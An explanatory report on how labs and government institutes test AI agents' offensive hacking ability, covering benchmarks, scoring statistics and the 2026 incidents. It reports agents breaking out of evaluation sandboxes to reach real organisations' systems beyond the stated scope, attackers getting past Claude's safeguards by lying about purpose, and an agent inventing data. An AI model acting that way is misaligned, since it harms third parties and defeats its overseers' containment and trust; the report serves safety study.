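# Testing AI agents on offensive hacking tasks: why labs do it, what the tests show, and what has gone wrong

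## What an offensive cyber evaluation is

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI agent can find and use weaknesses in computer systems. Testers set up a target, usually a small network built only for the test, and have an AI model try to break into it. The evaluation is called "offensive" because the model plays the attacker. The companies that develop the most capable models run these tests before release, as do the British and American governments and a few specialist firms. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and under what restrictions.

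### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). For example, an agent can arrange a train journey by looking up the timetable, comparing fares and buying the ticket, whereas a chatbot only writes out suggestions. The model needs extra software, called a scaffold, to pass its instructions to the tools and bring the results back. Test scores therefore depend on both the model and its scaffold. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a better scaffold raised one leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

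A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working way to use that flaw. If the vulnerability is a faulty door latch, the exploit is a way of moving the door that gets it open. Many vulnerabilities never yield a useful exploit, because using the flaw may gain an attacker nothing. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who maintain the software, so called because they have had zero days to fix it.

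Much of the testing uses capture-the-flag tasks, which human security specialists also train on. The solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Whoever builds the task knows that it can be solved. A cyber range is larger, a simulated network on which an agent can attempt a whole attack of many steps. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an AISI range that imitates a company's network. Going from initial reconnaissance to full control takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

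These tests should run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Sandboxes differ in what they block. In tests covered by UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately used a sandbox that separated the agents from its own systems but gave them access to the internet.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what a deployed model will do. A cyber classifier is a safeguard that detects and blocks requests or actions that look like hacking. In many evaluations, testers turn the classifiers off to measure what the model can do without them. Such an evaluation is a reduced-safeguard test, and its results describe a version of the model that ordinary customers cannot use.

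### One run, from the outside

Suppose testers want to know whether a new model can complete a moderately difficult hacking task. They set up three computers for an imaginary chain of garden centres and hide a line of text, called a flag, on one of them. The flag might be "heron-4471-teapot". The agent starts on a fourth machine with a command line and some ordinary software. In a paragraph of instructions, the testers tell it that the garden-centre computers are the target and that it should find the flag hidden somewhere on them and submit it.

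Good instructions also set out the scope, meaning which systems the testers intend the agent to use or attack and which actions they intend it to take. OpenAI (2026) described an AISI exercise in which agents had to get through three connected simulated environments to reach a final flag. The prompt listed the networks to attack and several other systems that were off limits.

An evaluation also sets a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during one attempt. Tokens are chunks of text, typically a little shorter than a word. AISI has stopped attempts at 2.5 million tokens on its easier capture-the-flag tasks and at 50 million on the harder ones, and has allowed up to 100 million on a cyber range.

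From here the agent works alone, without hints. It issues a command, reads the output, writes a few lines of reasoning and issues another command. It makes false starts and may, after a few hours, find a line of text that looks out of place on a garden centre's computer. The agent submits "heron-4471-teapot", a short program checks that it matches the original, and the run counts as a success. If the budget had run out first, the run would have counted as a failure. The testers then reset the machines and start again, because a model that succeeds once may well fail the next time. AISI typically averages five or ten attempts at each task.

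The program in this example checks only the flag. Someone has to read the transcript, the full record of the run, to find out how the agent got it, and that may not happen for some time. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 past runs and found that agents had reached real organisations' systems in a handful of them, the earliest in April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

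### Who runs the tests

Labs do much of this testing themselves. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, has published a framework for managing severe risks, and the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that all of them name advanced cyber threats as a key risk. A lab can test its own model in any configuration. Anthropic runs its cyber evaluations without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its public models. The models in the runs it reported in July 2026 still had their safety training, though the company sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack it. Anthropic runs these evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to customer data or its sensitive internal systems.

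AISI is the most visible of the outside testers. It is a British government organisation that has evaluated models since November 2023. By its own account, it dropped its original name, AI Safety Institute, on 14 February 2025. It had studied more than 30 systems by the time of its trends report. AISI describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" of the developers, which in practice means it can disable their cyber classifiers. It writes many of its own tasks, builds its own ranges and runs them in its own research environment, so it has been responsible for decisions about internet access and monitoring.

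The American counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST, it began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, including those in cybersecurity.

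The centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of government.

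The centre's position has since become less clear. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department. The AP's account in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If it doesn't resume publishing, the public will have to rely mostly on AISI for accounts of what government testers find.

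Contractors also run these evaluations. The most relevant here is Irregular, which Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes as a testing lab that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* says that OpenAI cites the firm's evaluations in several system cards, the reports that labs publish on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It also lists the UK government as a partner. Anthropic says it uses such firms because they offer a wider variety of test environments than one company could build and because they provide an independent assessment.

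Irregular's capture-the-flag tests for OpenAI and Anthropic were supposed to run without an internet connection, and the prompts stated that the models had none. As designed, this set-up was much narrower than AISI's open-internet ranges, but in the summer of 2026 agents reached real systems from both set-ups.

None of these outside evaluators is fully independent. They choose their own tasks and draw their own conclusions, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a model with its classifiers off, because only the developer can supply one.

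### From chat questions to real software

AISI began tracking cyber ability in 2023 with what it calls chat-based probing, in which testers asked a chatbot questions and judged its answers. This takes little effort and shows whether a model has relevant knowledge, but it provides little evidence of whether the model could complete a task after its first plan fails and it starts getting error messages.

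Capture-the-flag tasks test whether a model can carry out a hack. They spread as developers gave models tools, and by 2024 governments were running cyber tests on unreleased models. In a joint exercise, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release, covering cyber, biology, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic dates the start of its own cyber evaluations to February 2025, a few months after that exercise, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

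A capture-the-flag task tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack means linking dozens of steps across many machines and keeping track of them for hours or weeks. AISI makes this criticism even of its expert-level tasks, and it uses ranges to test the longer sequence. A range can also record how far an agent got, because it can have several flags along the route; one early AISI range had nine. Ranges have mostly lacked defenders, however, and AISI noted in its Mythos Preview evaluation that its own had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which makes a simulated company easier to attack than a well-run real one.

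The newest tests require models to find flaws that nobody has found before. Many older benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) use vulnerabilities whose causes and repairs are already public. These may have appeared in a model's training data, in which case its success is partly due to memory. Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5 model included two benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, that it describes as measuring the ability to find novel vulnerabilities. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, released in late June 2026, goes further by using real phones, routers, databases and hosted software with their normal defences in place. Irregular does not tell the model where to look, and it has planted no flaws in the challenges that test for discovery. It does fix the starting position, tools, budget and goal so that it can compare models, and a hidden flag proves success, as in the simpler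 tests. The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is. A failure is difficult to interpret because the model may have missed a way in or there may not have been one.

Evaluators still use the older tests alongside the newer ones. AISI tested Mythos Preview on both capture-the-flag tasks and ranges, and the runs in which Anthropic found its incidents were all capture-the-flag exercises. Not everyone in the industry thinks the newer methods are adequate. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios in July 2026 that the field was still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had got into another company's live systems. This was evidence on that question, though the evidence didn't come from a benchmark designed to measure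 it.

### Dual use

The Frontier Model Forum calls the use of language models in security "inherently dual use" because the ability to find a vulnerability helps both attackers who want to exploit it and defenders who want to repair it first. AISI says it uses its test results both to judge the potential for misuse and to see where a model could help defenders. FrontierCyber's first runs measured the ability to attack and also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real products, which Irregular is reporting to the companies concerned so they can fix them.

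Offensive and defensive skills do not overlap completely. AISI's tests also cover writing malware, which is harder to put to good use than a bug report. Attackers also have an advantage in timing, because a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair and get it installed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one system that has not yet been repaired. In many of their frameworks, labs therefore consider the balance between attackers and defenders as well as the skill itself, and try to anticipate abilities that would shift that balance towards attackers.

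## Why labs test for hacking ability

A developer does not know how well a new model can hack until someone tests it. Anthropic gives this as the reason for testing before release, while it can still decide who gets the model and on what terms. OpenAI says its evaluations also "inform the safeguards needed in advance of deployment". Safeguards that are too strict can hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparing the Astra model for release, that extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by defenders.

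UK AISI tests models to inform a wider audience. It describes its role as "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public", and it published its trends report to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of what models can do. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it measures how fast hacking ability is growing to help governments prepare, and that it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British businesses. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. A company that had planned its defences around the older estimate would have had a little over half the time it expected.

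### The threats behind the tests

A hacking test on a simulated computer is useful only if it measures skills that would matter in a real attack, so several labs begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model and how. In the method the Frontier Model Forum describes, a lab picks a severe outcome, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and may study past disasters like the Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya attack of 2017. It lists the steps an attacker would have to take and identifies those that slow attackers down, perhaps because they need rare skill or a lot of labour. The lab can then test whether the model makes those steps easier.

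Almost all the labs' frameworks cover help to unskilled attackers. Labs worry that someone with little training could carry out an attack that used to require a specialist. AI could also make attacks easier to repeat. An attacker who once targeted one company at a time might target fifty, and many novices together might give attackers an advantage over defenders. The Forum leaves open how labs should compare the total harm from many smaller attacks with the harm from one very large attack. If agents could carry out whole attacks without human direction, the attacker's own time and expertise would no longer limit the number of targets.

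The Forum acknowledges that labs' frameworks generally do not consider what highly skilled, well-funded groups could do with a model, although such groups may be able to cause the greatest harm. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI also considers the threat that the model might take unauthorised actions on its own, without an attacker, both during development and after release.

### What real attackers have done

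The best-known case of misuse involved one of those well-funded groups. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

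Anthropic based that estimate on its own records, mainly the volume and pace of the requests. It also cited the disparity between the data going into the model and the text coming out, which suggested that the agent was sifting stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic at first put the peak at "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person at a keyboard, so it is good evidence of automation. It is weaker evidence of how much judgement the agent exercised, since ordinary attack software is fast too. The agent also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its work.

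Several security specialists doubted the account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations could use to recognise the same attacker. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, as refusing to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". Beaumont's complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure. But the two objections concern the quality of the evidence and how independently the agent acted, and neither is evidence that the break-ins did not happen.

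A later case is better documented and involved a less capable attacker. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a server, found by Amazon's investigators, where a Russian-speaking criminal or a very small group had left attack plans, victims' data and home-made tools exposed. The files showed that the attacker had relied heavily on at least two commercial AI services. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker exploited weak passwords and other basic lapses to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium, and thought an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

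By September 2026, other attackers had adopted the espionage group's way of working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from the preceding months in which state services, criminals and lone individuals used agents to carry out attacks. These attackers used models below the company's most capable class. Labs test the next model because attackers may soon have something like it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives this as Anthropic's reason for studying the hacking ability of its most capable model before offering it to the wider public.

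### The upper-bound argument

Testers switch off some safeguards because they want to know the most a model could do. AISI speaks of "maximum capability" and OpenAI of "maximal cyber capabilities". The reasoning behind both phrases runs as follows:

1. Safeguards can fail. An attacker may trick a model into ignoring them, remove them, or use somebody else's access.
2. Once they have failed, the harm an attacker can do with the model depends on its underlying ability.
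3. Testers can measure underlying ability only with the safeguards off.
4. Testers therefore need reduced-safeguard tests to find out how much harm the model could do.

Safeguards can fail. The espionage group got past Claude's safety training by lying about the purpose of the work. In one of the criminal cases Anthropic described in 2026, attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* summarises NCSC guidance that people can remove the safeguards from openly published models entirely.

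It is much less clear how often safeguards fail. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal is only one layer of protection, and a classifier may still block a request that the model accepts. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, up to August 2026, though a company can report only the misuse it detects. Labs therefore have reason to prepare for safeguards to fail, but a test with reduced safeguards does not measure how likely that is.

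The second premise needs more qualification. In the Amazon case, the attacker had the same AI services throughout, yet largely failed against patched systems and moved on to easier ones. The harm depended on the targets' defences and on the attacker, who could not adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan. The attacker also mattered in the espionage case. Guru and colleagues gave the espionage group the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used about as many different techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out for the scaffold it had built to link the stages of an attack.

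Greater hacking ability raises the possible harm if other factors stay the same, but those factors vary widely. A skilled attacker can also make up for a model's weaknesses, so the two together may achieve more than an agent working alone in a test.

The third premise is right about safeguards that block. If a classifier stops an attempt halfway, the testers can't tell whether the model could have finished. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum says, developers often test before they apply any safety measures, again afterwards, and once more close to release. But a safeguard that only monitors the model need not interfere with the test. OpenAI ran one of its tests of Astra with safeguards in "observation-only mode", and AISI and Anthropic could in principle do the same. The argument therefore supports turning off blocking but not monitoring.

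Even with every block removed, the measured "upper bound" may be well below what a model can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so a serious attacker could afford many more runs. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of two cyber ranges, also found that performance kept rising with the token budget without reaching a plateau.

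To compare models over time, testers have to keep the conditions the same. AISI limits its trend measurements to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the trend. A tester who wants both a comparable figure and a realistic maximum has to run separate tests.

### The argument for realism

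The espionage campaign shows why testers now test agents instead of asking a chatbot questions. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the danger came from the agent's ability to complete one after another.

Cyber ranges test this ability to keep going, but an early failure can hide what the agent might have done later. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a UK AISI range that imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Capture-the-flag tasks are easier to interpret but less realistic, partly because the testers tell the agent exactly what to look for.

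Testers also make the targets look real. Anthropic says realistic details help show what a model could do in real settings. But an agent that strays onto a real company's system may then have little reason to think it has left the exercise. As the targets become more realistic, testers have to rely more on clear instructions about scope and on the sandbox's restrictions.

Live internet access is the hardest part of these tests to justify. UK AISI allowed it because a capable human attacker would have it and because agents needed to download tools. Both reasons are sensible, but neither obviously requires unrestricted access. Most of Anthropic's evaluations are meant to run without the internet. OpenAI tried to supply software through an internal service instead of a direct connection, but agents broke out through that service in July 2026. AISI has since admitted that it had accepted the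 risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its danger.

Labs can also get a real target by asking its owner. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which models looked for configuration mistakes in the institute's own cloud systems. Such an exercise shows how models perform on a system that people actually use, and it gives the owner a list of things to fix.

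### Objections to testing

The most obvious objection is that the test is itself dangerous. The incidents of summer 2026 showed that this danger is real, and the upper-bound argument had helped create the conditions for them. Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models were "intentionally running without cyber safeguards" in both its own incidents and AISI's. Testers also have to build a sandbox strong enough to contain the model before they know how capable the model is. Checks on the model's behaviour may not help much either, since Anthropic later said that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

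The labs reply that they can make testing safer. Anthropic says running without the usual safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concedes that the risks of internal testing grow with the models' ability. OpenAI now requires monitoring of every evaluation in which a model at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level has tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs it watches. In an interview in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says the companies should be testing even more than outside evaluators do, but that they badly need to improve their security.

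Testing seems justified. Without it, a lab would still have a capable model and would still give it tools for other work, but would know less about what the model might do with them. AISI's defence, that it exists to uncover such behaviour in "a controlled evaluation", is less convincing. Its agents were targeting real people, and a general network alarm caught them because nobody was watching the test.

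Critics also complain that alarming results make good advertising. A company that calls its model a dangerous hacker implies that the model is powerful, and may hope for rules that burden its competitors. According to heise, the security researcher Daniel Card called the espionage report "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Schneier believes OpenAI tried to present its July 2026 incident as a publicity success, but he does not believe labs set their models up to fail.

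A lab with a commercial motive can still be right, so it helps if outsiders can check its claims. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview itself and reported a marked improvement, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Marketing material would probably have omitted that caveat, although AISI depends on developers for access, as the last section explained. Alarming results can also hurt a lab commercially. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's protections. Suspicion of marketing is a good reason to want outside testers and published evidence, but it doesn't justify ending the tests.

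Published benchmarks might also help attackers. In the Amazon case, the criminal's AI tools drew on academic research about offensive AI agents, which the attack plans cited. AWS does not show that this research made the attacks succeed, and the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest methods. Ready-made attack software probably helps attackers more. Anthropic says freely available agent frameworks now reproduce much of what the espionage group built for itself.

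Testers can reduce this risk by keeping their harder tasks private, as AISI and Irregular do. Privacy also keeps the answers out of models' training data. OpenAI built an internal set of 20 recent software flaws for Astra when it began to worry that a public benchmark was no longer a fair test. But outsiders cannot repeat a private test, so they have to trust the tester, which brings back the problem of marketing.

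In a controlled trial, researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how well they do on the same security tasks. This gives more direct evidence of how much AI could help unskilled attackers than testing an agent working alone. Automated agent tests are cheaper to repeat across many models, and they suit the threat of attacks without human direction.

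Records of real attacks avoid the artificiality of tests, but they cover only models that attackers can already use, so a lab deciding whether to release a new model cannot wait for them. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they included only Claude accounts with enough detail to analyse. Their score measures how worrying the misuse was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

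## How a test run becomes a score

The run on the garden-centre computers produced one result, which was whether the agent submitted the right flag. A published score combines many such results. To interpret it, readers need to know what the testers gave the agent, what they counted as success, how long they let it work and how they combined the runs.

### The main test designs

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) lists eleven earlier security benchmarks for AI agents. Only four require the agent to exploit a flaw, and the others test related skills, such as reproducing a known flaw or repairing it. Benchmark designs differ mainly in how much help the agent gets at the start and how much it must accomplish.

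| Test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 capture-the-flag tasks | Retrieving the flag | Large real programs, attacks across a network |
| CyberGym | 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects | An input that makes the program crash | Turning the crash into an attack |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it | Retrieving a flag by using the assigned flaw | Finding the flaw, partial progress |
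| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in one browser component, each with its repair | Up to 16 stages on the way to a full exploit | Finding the flaw, other kinds of software |
| The Last Ones | A foothold in a simulated company network | Steps completed, out of 32 | The first break-in, active defenders |
| Cooling Tower | A foothold in a simulated industrial network | Steps completed, out of 7 | The first break-in, active defenders |
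| Expert-led search | Current, real software and a goal | An exploit that experts confirm | A known level of difficulty |

Cybench uses small programs with artificial flaws. CyberGym uses real flaws, but its main condition for success is a crash, as *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) points out. A crash shows that the agent has reached the flaw, but getting from there to control of the program is usually harder. CyberGym and ExploitBench both start from known flaws, although Anthropic has described them as measuring the ability to find novel vulnerabilities. ExploitBench also gives the agent the fix, which shows where the flaw is.

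ExploitGym begins roughly where CyberGym stops. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn these into a working exploit. It can read the flag only by running code with privileges it should not have. Wang and colleagues add a second check, in which another AI agent, the judge, reads the transcript and decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them came through some other flaw, so its official count was 120, which lowered its score from 23% of the tasks to 13%. The lower figure is better for comparing models on equal terms, but the higher one is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether a model can break into a program.

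Judges make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human verdicts on 58 runs. The first agreed with the humans on all 58, and the second on 56. In most of the study, both judges scored each success, and people settled the 6% of cases where the judges disagreed. Only the second judge scored the runs with Claude Mythos Preview, and both of its known errors were accepting exploits it should have rejected.

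ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, uses no AI judges. Lee and Brumley object to pass-or-fail scoring because it gives the same zero to a model that can barely crash a program and one that almost controls it. All 41 flaws in the test are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The agent earns credit first for reaching the faulty code and triggering the fault, then for gaining more control over the program's memory, and finally for running code of its own. Ordinary programs check each stage with random values that change every time, so an agent can't earn credit by printing the expected answer. ExploitBench leaves V8's normal defences on, whereas ExploitGym's headline results come from runs with the defences off. The drawback of ExploitBench is that it covers only one product.

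A range requires the agent to link many such steps. The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four connected sub-networks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The range's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses to track progress during a run. Cooling Tower, the industrial range, has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. When a model stalls halfway through a range, AISI can't tell from the step count whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long job.

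Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* addresses the same difficulty with branching attack scenarios. Irregular reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they must order tasks or recover from their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests "underestimate operational risk". But these failures seem to support the opposite conclusion, since a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its single-task scores suggest.

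In an expert-led search, the model looks for flaws that nobody has prepared in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes searches in which the model received source code, common research tools and the goal of breaking into a widely used browser or operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the work. After the model's first success against the browser, the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked it to adapt the exploit to the official version. A search like this is closer to a case study than to a score, because it had only two targets and nobody knows how many human experts would have succeeded under the same conditions.

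Irregular's FrontierCyber also uses real products, but it has 226 challenges, enough to report the score as a percentage. The firm has to predict how hard each challenge will be, and the predictions can be poor. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled Easy, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones.

The score also depends on what testers give the model. XBOW, a security company, had ten experts test Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model did worse without access to the running system than without the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. A test that supplied only source code would have understated what the model could do.

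### Counting successes

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. On a range, testers can also report the average number of steps completed. This counts partial progress but doesn't show how much it varied between attempts. Suppose one model completes 16 of the 32 steps every time, while another completes all 32 half the time and none the other half. Both average 16, but only the second ever takes over the network. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a gain of six steps may mean much more at one point in the attack than at another.

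Ten attempts are a small sample. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three attempts out of ten, and AISI later got six out of ten with a newer version. It would be easy to conclude that the model had become twice as good. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty a small sample leaves. One common kind, the Wilson interval, takes the observed success rate p and the number of attempts n and gives the range

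( p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in ten give a range of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%. The two ranges overlap, and a true success rate of 45% would fit either result.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that the two versions are equally good, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If chance alone distributed the nine successes among the 20 attempts, the split between the versions would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, and this is better evidence that it is stronger.

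A modest success rate can still worry a defender, because attackers can try again. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, since the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

The independence assumption matters a lot. An average of 30% across many tasks could mean that the model has a 30% chance on every task, or that it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven. In the second case, further attempts don't help. On a real network, a failed first attempt might also alert the defenders.

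Some scores include repeated attempts. OpenAI runs each ExploitBench task five times and counts every stage that the model reached in any of the five. If the attempts together reach seven of the 16 stages, the task earns 7/16, or 44%. If the agent runs its own code at the end of any attempt, the task earns 100%, regardless of the other four. OpenAI then averages the results over the 41 flaws. The final score reflects the best a model can do in five tries, so it is not comparable to an average of single tries.

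### Time horizon

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, since 60% on easy tasks may show less ability than 20% on hard ones. The time horizon instead expresses ability in human working time. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR, a research non-profit, developed this method for software tasks, and *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applied it to five cyber benchmarks.

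A simple curve of this kind is

success rate = 1 ÷ ( 1 + (t/h)^b )

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and let b be 1. It succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes.

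AISI uses the stricter 80% threshold for its main trend. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes is how long the tasks take a person, and the model may be much faster or slower. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's collection, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

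The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. If the horizon is H now and the doubling time is d months, a steady trend gives a horizon of H × 2^(m/d) after m months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year under AISI's November 2025 doubling-time estimate of eight months, and to about 94 minutes under its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months.

These estimates depend on fairly thin data. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and those have few human timings. The choice of models matters less, since the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

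Studies agree more closely on how fast the horizon is growing than on how long it is. *AI Task Length Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of 2025. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 but a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Those models came out about ten months after the earlier ones, which at these growth rates would account for a factor of three or four, but the two horizons differ by a factor of 30. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks, the human timings and the set-up, so a horizon quoted without those details is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

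### What distorts a score

A model's score depends on its token budget, and AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds a little over five points. Gaining another five would take one more doubling, to 100 million tokens.

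Irregular suggests choosing a budget for each run by cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. A thrifty attacker might choose the budget where cost per success is lowest. A wealthy attacker could spend more, so testers who want to know the most a model can do should also go beyond that budget.

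Testers also disagree about how to limit a run. ExploitGym's published runs stopped after two hours, and the two best models ran out of time on 24% and 36% of the tasks. Lee and Brumley object that a time limit penalises a model whose provider is slow that day, while a spending limit penalises a model with a high price. They allow 300 turns instead, each made up of some reasoning and one action. But one model may reason for much longer in a turn than another.

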